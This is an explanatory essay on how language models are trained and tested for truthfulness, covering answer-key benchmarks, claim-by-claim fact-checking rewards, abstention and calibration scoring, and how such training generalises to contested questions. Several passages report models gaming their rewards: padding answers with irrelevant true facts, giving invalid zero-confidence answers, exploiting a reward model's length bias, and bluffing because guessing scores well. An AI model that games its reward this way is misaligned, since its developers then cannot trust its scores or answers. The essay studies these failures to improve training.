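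Delayed feedback works in a shop because the television eventually arrives and the customer can check whether it has 8K resolution. A student who reads a one-sided account of the war's causes may never find out that it was one-sided. A historian could show her what the account left out, but simulating that correction would require some view of which omissions matter.

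## Truthfulness training on questions with an answer key

When a question has an answer key, a developer can score a model's answer without asking anyone how convincing it is. A program or another model compares the answer with the key, and an answer that does not match gets no credit for sounding confident. This is the most direct remedy for a reward that favours rhetoric, but it works only on questions that have a key or can be rewritten to have one.

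### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions for testing finished models, but developers who train on short answers need questions of the same kind. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that each question had to have a single answer that nobody could dispute and that would not change over time. Question writers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask which city or which company.

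A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second person didn't think it had a single, indisputable answer, or if the supporting sources all came from one website. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* gives "easy grading" as the reason for requiring a single answer.

The questions are hard because they are obscure, not because people disagree about the answers. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its models was wrong. About a third of the reference answers are dates, and nearly a quarter are people's names.

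"What caused the First World War?" would break the first rule. A question writer could change it to "On what date did Germany declare war on Russia?", which has one correct answer (1 August 1914) but is a different question.

Some questions with several answers remained in the set. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated that about 3 per cent of the set was faulty. One faulty question was about the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's painted Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. Most of their cuts dealt with other problems, such as 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but one step removed about 100 questions that were ambiguous or whose sources gave more than one answer. Developers still test models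 on this version, as in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a newer model.

The grading also assumes one answer. For the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the correct answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" wrong, even if the response describes van Dijk as uncertain. This is reasonable for a football match, but a historian asked which government was responsible for the First World War would often have to name more than one.

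### Long answers checked claim by claim

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, but a developer can split it into claims and check each one. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) do this with a language model, which checks each claim against documents found by a search. The score is usually precision, the share of claims that the documents support.

Tian and colleagues turned such checks into preference data in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). A model wrote several answers to each question, and an automatic estimate of truthfulness, rather than a rater, ranked them. The higher-ranked answer in each pair counted as the preferred one. The questions asked for biographies or facts about medical conditions, and the researchers used only people and conditions with a Wikipedia page because FActScore checks answers against an article. *FLAME* (2024) describes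 the same method with ten biographies of each person, which gives up to 45 pairs per person.

These projects scored the answers once, before training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, wanted to score new answers continually during reinforcement learning, so they cut the time their checker, VeriScore, took per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. A language model could not reliably pick factual questions out of real conversations, so they had Llama 4 write about 7,000 questions that people might plausibly ask and that required factual knowledge.

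Precision alone is easy to exploit. A model that states one fact correctly scores as well as a model that states fifty, so it can raise its score by saying less. If the reward also counts correct facts, the model can add facts that have nothing to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration lawyer about whom it had few details, and went on to recite correct facts about immigration law. They therefore combined three terms:

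reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the search supports. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of detail, and μ sets the weight of overall quality. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The table shows how different versions of the reward affected the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, averaged over six sets of questions. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

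| Reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and quality | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least helpful answers, because the model padded them with true but general statements. The quality term corrected this but slightly reduced precision. However, this term is a language model's overall judgment of which answer is better, so the reward again depends partly on a general impression, although with a low weight (μ was 0.1). *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar compromise, which combines a factual checklist with a preference-trained reward model to keep the answers readable.

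The gain in precision is large, but Chen and colleagues measured it only with automatic checkers. Human verification would have cost about $4 per answer, by one estimate. They trained with their fast checker and ran the final test with the original VeriScore, but the two share a design. *Mask-DPO* (2025) reports a stricter precaution, adding FActScore to the evaluation because a different checker had supplied the training data.

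### Ten true claims from one school

Suppose a chatbot explains the causes of the First World War in ten claims, all drawn from historians who put most of the blame on Germany. For example, it says that Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in early July 1914, had been expanding its navy since 1898, and had a war plan that called for an attack through Belgium. All ten claims are true, so the answer scores ten out of ten. It leaves out that Russia ordered general mobilisation before Germany did and that Serbian officers had helped the Sarajevo assassins. These omissions don't lower the score, because the checker examines only the claims in the answer.

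A broader answer can even score lower than a one-sided one. An answer that also covers Russian mobilisation, the alliances and nationalism in the Balkans might make twelve claims and get a date wrong in one of them. In the formula used by Chen and colleagues, the precision term is then 11/13, or about 0.85, compared with 10/11, or about 0.91, for the one-sided answer. The term for detail does not reverse this order at the weights they tried. The quality term can, but only if the judging model prefers the broader answer, and not the one-sided one, to the reference answer, in which case the broader answer scores about 0.95. So whether this reward favours breadth depends on the judging model's overall impression, which the fact-checking was meant to replace.

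To penalise omissions, a developer would need to measure recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, which requires a list of those facts. Chen and colleagues regard existing methods as unreliable. VeriScore estimates recall by dividing the number of supported claims by the median number of claims in answers to similar questions. This measures how much an answer says without checking which relevant facts it omits, and can give a recall above 100 per cent.

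VeriScore also extracts verifiable claims. "Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August" qualifies, but "Germany bears most of the blame" may not, even though a reader is more likely to remember it. If the checker skips the sentence about blame, the model can assert it firmly without penalty. If the checker includes it, the verdict may depend on which historians the search happens to find.

### Guessing and abstaining

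A model can still bluff when its answers are scored against an exact key. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring encourages this. If a right answer gets 1 point and everything else gets 0, a model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know."

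DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers also examined ten popular benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know".

This is a rival explanation for confident errors, one of the faults that Wachter and colleagues describe. A model can learn to make them from an automatic test that does not score style, even if no rater prefers assertive answers.

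The remedy is to charge for mistakes. If a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, the average score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is positive only when p is above one half, so a model that is less than 50 per cent sure scores better by abstaining. For any other threshold t, Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at t / (1 − t). The penalty is 9 points when t is 0.9 and 3 points when t is 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). They want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in each question's instructions, so that a model can adjust.

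The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In the SimpleQA results that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4o got 38.2 per cent of the questions right and 60.8 per cent wrong, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9 per cent right and 36.1 per cent wrong. GPT-4o has higher accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude scores −7.2.

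Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tested the rule by training small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions with reference answers. A two-way reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A three-way reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Under the two-way reward, an abstention and an error score the same, so training does not favour abstaining over answering wrongly. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 on CRAG, with and without retrieved documents; the remaining answers were abstentions.

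| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 43.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.9 | 71.1 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| Two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 39.5 |
| Three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 56.6 | 19.4 |

Without documents, the two-way reward made the model slightly more accurate but also raised its share of wrong answers from 44.5 to 57.2 per cent, because the model stopped abstaining. Accuracy was about four points lower with the three-way reward than with the two-way reward, but the share of wrong answers was less than half as large. On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5 per cent.

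Supervised fine-tuning did worst, likely because, as Wei, Yang and colleagues suggest, training a model to imitate correct answers it does not know also teaches it to produce answers beyond its knowledge. This supports the Oxford researchers' suspicion of fine-tuning, but the mechanism has little to do with persuasion.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than a, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. With documents, the trained models abstained on 15.4, 24.0 and 33.7 per cent of questions respectively, rising as the formula predicts. The neutral reward had the best truthfulness score, which is unsurprising because the score counts answers the same way as that reward. The method's lead over the alternatives is more persuasive,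 because it remained when the researchers changed the value of an abstention in the score.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Abstention gives a reader only two levels of confidence. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), train a model to state a probability q that its answer is right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if it states 70 per cent, but only 0.40 if it states 100 per cent. In general, a model earns the most by stating the true probability p, which gives an average of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

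The form of the penalty can strongly affect accuracy. The logarithmic score is another standard penalty that rewards honest probabilities, but it has no upper limit. Under a logarithmic version of this reward, a model that has a 30 per cent chance of being right and reports it accurately averages about −0.31, but it can score 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. In a toy task, a model trained this way learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, accuracy was 34.4 per cent and calibration was nearly as good.

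These rules work well against bluffing about dates, but poorly for questions about the causes of the First World War, where the difficulty is seldom ignorance. Historians know a great deal about those causes, so "I don't know" would be a bad answer. If a model said it was 60 per cent confident that Germany was mainly to blame, no reference answer could show whether 60 was too high. Saying that historians disagree would be correct and useful, but it has no obvious place in a grading scheme that allows only right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues accept that these three categories are incomplete and that ambiguous questions do not fit their definition of an error.

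### Where the answer key ends

Verifiable rewards have become central to training reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives an unusually detailed account of the tasks used to train one such model. Rules or automatic tests could score nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, about 53,000 logic puzzles, 30,000 programming problems and several thousand repairs to real software. The other 25,000 tasks, less than a sixth of the total, were too open or too varied in wording for a rule to score.

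MiniMax excluded some problems from the first group even though they had right answers. It removed mathematical proofs, which are either valid or not, because its checker compared only final answers. It also removed true-or-false questions, which a model can guess, and problems with several parts. It rewrote multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself, and it kept only problems that a strong model solved sometimes but not too reliably.

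The 25,000 general tasks were of two kinds. Some, mostly in science and other factual subjects, had a correct answer that people could phrase in different ways, so a reward model judged whether the response matched it. Others, such as creative writing, had no correct answer. For each of these, MiniMax used another model's response, chosen for its quality, as a reference. The reward model gave −1, 0 or 1 depending on whether the new response was worse than, similar to or better than the reference. MiniMax does not mention contested questions in its account, but one about the causes of a war would presumably be in the second group.

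This reward model brought back a familiar bias toward longer responses, whether or not their reasoning was better. Corrections made in advance often failed to prevent this during training, so MiniMax had to monitor response length throughout and adjust the reward model whenever the trained model began to exploit the bias. Rule-based rewards avoided this problem on mathematics, but not on tasks without a correct answer.

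*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards a model both for a correct final answer and for the average factual accuracy of the steps that led to it. The second part can catch a right answer reached through false statements, but the final answer still has to be checked against a key.

Some developers use preference labels as the answer key. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. In training, such a model earns a "verifiable" reward if its choice matches the preference label. A match shows only that the model agreed with somebody's judgement, so a question with several defensible answers can be used in training as if it had only one.

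One of their examples concerns the causes of the French Revolution. The preferred answer lists economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and debt, while the other mainly blames Louis XVI's weakness as a ruler. The reward model earns its reward by choosing the preferred answer, but its critique describes both answers as factually correct and praises the preferred one for its structure. The human annotator had criticized the other answer as historically inaccurate. But how much the king's weakness mattered is partly a matter of interpretation, and the label records only which answer was preferred.

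Wang and colleagues found that 20 to 30 per cent of leading models' correct choices came with a flawed critique, whereas correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. The study counted a critique as flawed if it did not match the main points of a human one, so on contested questions some of the "flawed" critiques may reflect reasonable disagreement.

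The charge that training rewards rhetoric is therefore weaker where training uses a real answer key, and *TruthRL* shows that a suitable scoring rule can also reduce confident errors. But the charge that training favours easily verified facts has become more plausible. InstructGPT's raters could compare answers to any question, and most of the prompts they judged were open-ended. MiniMax drew most of its reinforcement learning tasks from problems that a program could check, and started with those alone before mixing in the rest. Its task counts show that how hard answers are to check can determine which questions a model practises on, regardless of what raters like. However, they describe only one company, and they do not show that answers about the causes of a war got worse.

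## How far truthfulness training carries over to other questions

Developers can only train on questions they can score, but users ask many others. If training on dates and biographies made a model more careful with facts in general, it would matter less that nobody can write an answer key for the causes of the First World War. Researchers call this carrying over of trained behaviour generalisation, and how much of it to expect depends on how the new questions differ from the old ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on short questions about when each country entered the war. The developer could then test it on:

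- similar questions from another source, such as when each country entered the Second World War
- harder questions, such as the order in which the powers mobilised in 1914
- questions that need a long answer, such as a request for a page on the diplomacy of July 1914
- contested questions, such as who was to blame

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Recent results that favour truthfulness training come almost entirely from similar questions, so they are weak evidence about the question of blame.

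### What TruthfulQA measures

Several studies of generalisation use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 handwritten questions in 38 categories. The questions are meant to draw out popular misconceptions, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat.

In the single-answer version, MC1, the model picks the one correct answer from a short list. Another version, MC2, lists more than one true answer, but these must be compatible with one another, so MC2 does not test how a model handles rival positions.

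A high score on TruthfulQA shows that a model can tell a popular misconception from the accepted correction, but not that it can handle a contested question. For example, the view that Germany bears most of the blame for the First World War is popular, and informed people defend it. A model would be wrong to dismiss this view as a myth or to present it as settled. TruthfulQA can't detect either mistake, because its answer key marks every option as true or false.

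### Preference training with and without fact-checking

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, changed preference data to put truth ahead of the original preferences. They had GPT-4o-mini mark each answer in a public set of about 80,000 pairs as factual or not. They swapped the preferred and rejected answers when the preferred one was false and the rejected one true. They also had a language model write false versions of true answers. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

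Their method, F-DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, DPO measures how far training has shifted the model towards A:

m = log(p_new(A) / p_old(A)) − log(p_new(B) / p_old(B))

F-DPO then makes the following loss as small as possible:

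loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ × Δ))

Δ is 1 if A is true and B is false. Otherwise it is 0, and the formula is ordinary DPO. With λ set to 100, the model has to shift much further towards a true answer before the loss becomes small, so pairs that differ in truth have more influence than pairs that differ only in style.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model already trained as an assistant, on 500 TruthfulQA questions. The last column of the table gives ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording of the model's own answers matches that of reference answers.

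| Further training | MC1 | MC2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.315 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.371 | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on factual answers only | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.383 |
| Standard DPO | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.318 |
| F-DPO | 0.585 | 0.531 | 0.306 |

F-DPO raised the number of correct choices by about 42 out of 500, which is probably a real gain. Standard DPO lowered the number by 14. Chaduvula and colleagues say this loss confirms that preference training harms factuality unless it includes factual supervision, but a drop that small could easily be chance, and the MC2 score rose slightly.

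The improvement was also in choosing answers rather than writing them. After F-DPO, the model's written answers matched the reference answers slightly less closely. The researchers attribute this to shorter, more cautious answers, which is possible, since similarity in wording is a poor measure of truth.

On held-out examples from the researchers' own data, standard DPO increased the share of badly inaccurate answers in five of seven models and reduced it in the other two. F-DPO did better than standard DPO in all seven, but left the smallest Gemma model slightly less accurate than it was before this training. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and these scores, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as accurate. TruthfulQA avoids this problem by using a fixed answer key, but the researchers report those results for only one model, their best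 performer.

An older study, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024), found a clearer loss from general preference data. The researchers trained four small models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, on roughly 100,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied either RLHF or DPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's single-answer questions fell by an average of 25 per cent, apparently in relative terms, since they elsewhere call the decrease slight.

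The same training had mixed effects on other tests. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8 per cent to about 40 per cent. But their rate of agreement with stereotypes about groups of people rose from under 0.4 to over 0.8. Li and colleagues suspect sycophancy, because the models were given each stereotype and asked whether they agreed.

Li's experiment measures a side effect of learning to please raters rather than how honesty generalises, because the models were not trained for truthfulness. InstructGPT, by contrast, improved slightly on TruthfulQA after human feedback. OpenAI's instructions to its raters covered truthfulness, and its largest model was about 25 times the size of Li's largest, so either difference might explain why the results differ.

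Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the decline in Li's experiment and also did the most damage in the F-DPO comparison, even when the examples were factual. Evidently, a model that learns to imitate true answers won't necessarily recognise true answers to other questions.

### Learning when to decline

*TruthRL* offers better evidence that a truthful habit can carry over to other questions. Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a reward that scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer. They then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, which consists of real search queries, and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The table gives the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 answered correctly and incorrectly without retrieved documents. It abstained on the rest.

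| Training on CRAG | NaturalQuestions, right / wrong | HotpotQA, right / wrong | MuSiQue, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 / 49.2 | 34.0 / 53.9 | 10.5 / 64.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.8 / 69.2 | 30.5 / 69.5 | 9.1 / 90.9 |
| RLHF | 23.3 / 60.8 | 17.9 / 57.3 | 5.0 / 77.8 |
| Reward without credit for abstaining | 47.4 / 52.6 | 40.2 / 59.8 | 16.4 / 83.6 |
| *TruthRL* reward | 43.8 / 30.9 | 33.2 / 18.9 | 8.2 / 16.0 |

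The model's habit of declining to answer carried over to all three sets, with few correct answers lost. Its accuracy without documents stayed level or fell slightly, but training on one set of facts could hardly have taught it the facts in another. When it had documents to consult, its accuracy rose on all three sets, by 2.5 to 8.8 percentage points, so it had also become better at using sources.

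RLHF had the opposite pattern. It reduced wrong answers on CRAG itself from 44.5 to 35.3 per cent but increased them on the other three sets. A Qwen model showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. A developer who had tested only on CRAG would have concluded that RLHF made the model more truthful. The effect also depended on whether the model had documents to read. With them, the RLHF version of Llama made slightly fewer errors than the untrained model on every set.

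Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, report smaller gains. They trained Llama 3 and Mistral models on quiz, science and search questions, with a reward that depends on both whether an answer is correct and how consistently the model can answer the question. They then tested the models on WebQuestions, which they had not used in training. Their truthfulness score is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and declines to answer.

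Training raised this score on WebQuestions by 2.9 percentage points for each model, compared with prompting the original models. On the three sets used in training, the average rose by four to five points for Llama and about six for Mistral, so roughly half of the gain, or a little more, carried over. Precision, which covers only questions the model knows, carried over less well for Llama, rising by about eight points on those three sets but only 1.3 on WebQuestions. The full *FAITH* system scores somewhat higher on WebQuestions than these figures imply, but that improvement comes from looking up passages in Wikipedia, not from generalisation.

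All of these new sets consist of factual questions with reference answers. The results show that a model trained to admit ignorance on one set will often admit it on another. These results would be more useful for a factual question, such as who mobilised first in 1914, than for one with several defensible answers, such as who was to blame for the war.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Experts can quickly check answers to easy questions but may be unable to check answers to the hardest ones. Developers would therefore like to train on easy questions and rely on the model, or on a reward model, to apply the same standard to hard ones.

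To test how far training carries over, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained the open model LLaMA-30B as a reward model, which picks the better of two responses. They trained it on one kind of task and tested it on another, in 69 combinations. Guessing would be right half the time. After training on easy pattern puzzles, the model was right 75 per cent of the time on much harder ones, about halfway between guessing and the near-perfect score it could reach by training on the hard puzzles themselves. After training on Python programming, it was right 84 per cent of the time on questions about American history.

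The researchers also picked out 15 varied tests on which ordinary fine-tuning did not carry over well. These include two of their six easy-to-hard tests, one on programming and one on general instructions, as well as TruthfulQA after training on a mixture of general instructions and exam questions.

Clymer and colleagues tested whether the good results meant that the reward models had learned what makes a response correct. They wrote examples in which a correct response differs from a human-sounding one. In a simplified version of one test, the user asks for an animal that barks and says not to reply in capitals, even though a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often preferred the reply in capitals. They also favoured common misconceptions, and favoured accurate answers even when the instructions called for inaccurate ones.

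The trained reward models often chose the response to which the original language model assigned a higher probability. They did so on 70 per cent of the test examples, but chose the correct response on only 66 per cent. This resembles the Oxford researchers' worry that language models replace truth with what people commonly write, except that here the problem is in the model that scores the answers. Clymer and colleagues could not establish whether the reward models relied on probability itself or on features that go with it, such as an agreeable tone. Larger models did better on the straightforward tests but not, on average, on those designed to expose such failures.

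A few relevant examples were often enough to correct the fault. Replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples from the new task completely changed the result for most of the combinations tested. This is encouraging for hard questions that an expert can settle with enough time, because a developer could pay an expert to answer six of them. It helps less with contested questions, where experts would disagree about which of two responses to mark as correct.

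An inaccurate reward model does less harm if its confidence falls on unfamiliar questions. Clymer and colleagues measured this by sorting reward models' choices into five bands by stated probability, then comparing the probability in each band with the share of choices that were right. On the 15 hard tests, the typical gap was 0.37 after ordinary fine-tuning, so a choice with 90 per cent confidence might be right only about half the time. Methods that read the model's internal representations reduced the gap to about 0.3. But the accuracy of even the best of these methods was close to or below chance on 6 of the 15 tests.

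Calibration also has to be judged alongside accuracy. Random guessing had a calibration gap of only 0.01, because a guesser that always states 50 per cent confidence is right half the time. In *TruthRL*, training improved both calibration and accuracy. The model became more confident overall, but a smaller share of its confident answers were wrong. Wei and colleagues tested this on questions like those used in training, so the result doesn't show whether calibration would also improve on new subjects.

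### Difficulty and the decline of "I don't know"

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined how ordinary development had affected models' answers to easy and hard questions. They compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They rated each question's difficulty by the percentage of people expected to fail it, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

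Models with instruction tuning or human feedback were correct more often than the raw models, but they were also wrong more often because they avoided far fewer questions. Many of the new errors were sensible-looking answers to difficult questions, and people checking the outputs often missed them.

The models did better on questions that people find easy, but they weren't reliable at any level of difficulty. None of the LLaMA models reached 60 per cent accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and showed no clear improvement on easy ones. So a user who has seen a model solve a hard anagram can't assume it will solve a three-letter one.

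The loss of avoidance partly reflects how the study counts it. Its avoidant answers include deliberate refusals, but also text that does not address the question, which raw models often produce. Replying to a sum with another sum, for example, is not a sign of caution, so training a model to answer the sum is an improvement even if some of its answers are wrong.

The comparison also mixes several kinds of training. In nine pairs of models, the two models differ only in whether developers trained them further. Six of those pairs compare a BLOOM model with a version fine-tuned on a range of tasks without human feedback. Only the three LLaMA 2 pairs isolate the effect of further training that included RLHF.

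These are old models, and Zhou and colleagues did not study training aimed at truthfulness. *TruthRL* suggests that such training can reverse the trend. MuSiQue is hard, and Llama without this training answered only about one in ten of its questions correctly. Training a model on CRAG cut its wrong answers on MuSiQue by three-quarters. The improvement again came from a willingness to decline, which carried over from easier questions to harder ones.

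### From short answers to long ones

None of these experiments trains a model to be truthful in short answers and then checks the facts in its long answers. *TruthRL* and *FAITH* both train and test on questions with brief answers. F-DPO trains on full responses and tests on multiple-choice questions.

Truthfulness training on short questions may not carry over well to long answers. If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with twenty claims contains at least one error 64 per cent of the time. Long answers also need a different kind of caution. A model that doubts its only claim can say "I don't know", but a model writing a page about July 1914 should leave out or qualify the one telegram it is unsure of and keep the rest. Training on short questions gives it no practice in this. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by training on long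 answers from the start.

A mathematics test in *TruthRL* gives some indirect evidence. Wei and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school problems that usually take several written steps, to test the models they had trained on CRAG. The table shows Llama 3.1's scores as percentages.

| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
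| Fine-tuning on reference answers or "I don't know" | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning | 79.5 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| *TruthRL* reward | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

Two of the models, both trained to imitate answers without reasoning, almost stopped solving problems that the original could solve easily. The model trained to imitate written-out reasoning lost little of this ability, and the one trained with the *TruthRL* reward lost none. The most likely explanation is that the first two learned to answer immediately, which works for naming a capital city but not for a four-step sum. If so, training on short answers can make a model worse at problems that take several steps, and the damage depends on the training method rather than the facts covered.

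The second of these models also declined far too many questions. For its training, the researchers had changed the answer to a question to "I don't know" if the original model failed it 256 times in a row. The new model declined more than nine in ten mathematics problems, most of which the original could do.

Length can also mislead a reward model. In another of the GENIES tests, the better response was always the shorter one during training and always the longer one during testing. The reward model kept relying on length even when a tenth of its training examples contradicted the rule. A judge trained mainly on short factual answers could likewise mark down a full account of a war because it is long. This would depend on the data, since many reward models have learned from human ratings to favor longer responses.

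### From settled facts to contested matters

None of these studies directly tests whether truthfulness training on settled questions improves answers to contested ones. A direct test would have a model answer contested questions before and after training on questions with an answer key. People who disagree with one another would then judge whether each answer was accurate and presented their own position fairly. The nearest experiments test reward models and don't measure the quality of answers.

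In one GENIES test, for example, reward models trained on mathematics compare comments from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The topics are contested, but upvotes determine which answer counts as correct, so a reward model could score well by recognising popular arguments, whether or not they are sound. A student who checked 23 of these pairs agreed with the votes on only 14.

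*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this kind of generalisation. The researchers trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then used them to score political opinions. The true and false statements came from four sources: TruthfulQA, facts drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. For each source, they trained Pythia models of three sizes, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

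GPT-3.5 wrote the opinions in 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. A reward model that had learned only to recognise truth should give similar scores to two equally defensible opinions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training source, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually favoured them more strongly. Those 11 include at least two of the three models trained on TruthfulQA, so training on its answers did not make these reward models politically neutral.

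The lean differed by topic. In a regression across the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements scored on average about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored about 0.15 points higher on the death penalty and very slightly higher on taxation. If the scores work as in the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps are modest, and the favoured statement would win about 56 per cent of comparisons on unions and 54 per cent on the death penalty.

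Training a language model on such scores could amplify the lean, as in the earlier illustration of polish and truth. At β = 0.1, a model that started undecided would give the left-leaning statement on unions about 91 per cent of the time. This figure is a calculation, as Fulay and colleagues did not train any language models on the scores.

The cause is unclear. Explicitly political examples made up about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of the other sources, and the lean appeared even after the researchers removed the ones they found. To test whether superficial wording was responsible, they also trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of three words. It did not show a similar lean on three of the sources, but it did on the fourth, the facts written by language models, so wording may explain that part of the result.

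Some of the lean could also come from truthfulness training working as intended. A pair of statements on climate change may include factual claims, and one side's claims may be closer to the scientific evidence. That explanation works less well for the death penalty or labour unions, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree. The models may also have learned to associate factual writing with certain political positions from the text they were first trained on.

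Fulay and colleagues also found a left lean in three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, so truthfulness data are not its only source. Replacing raters' preferences with verified facts would therefore not have been enough to remove it. The experiment is small and dated, though, and it defines left and right in mostly American terms. It also tested only one-sided statements. A reward model that scores pro-union statements slightly higher than anti-union ones might still score an answer that sets out both sides above either.

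Newer training methods may also fail to help with contested questions because of how they label answers. Chaduvula and colleagues concede that F-DPO's labels, which mark each answer as simply factual or not, don't capture missing caveats or answers that are correct but misleading, and that their definition of factuality doesn't allow for questions whose answer is ambiguous. Like claim checking, F-DPO therefore misses accounts that are accurate but one-sided.

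*FAITH* could do worse on such questions. Dong and colleagues have the model answer each training question six times and label the model "honest" on that question only if all six answers mean the same thing. This makes sense when the question is what year the war began. But if the question is why it began, a model that stressed German policy in three answers and the alliance system in the other three would count as dishonest, even if every answer was accurate and historians would defend them all.

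## How disagreement among raters becomes a single answer

Like *FAITH*, standard preference training does not allow for reasonable disagreement. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer one score, as if raters all wanted the same thing and differed only by chance. That is roughly true for questions about dates. On many other questions, raters disagree because they read the question differently, weigh the evidence differently or want different things, and the preference data do not record which of these reasons applies.

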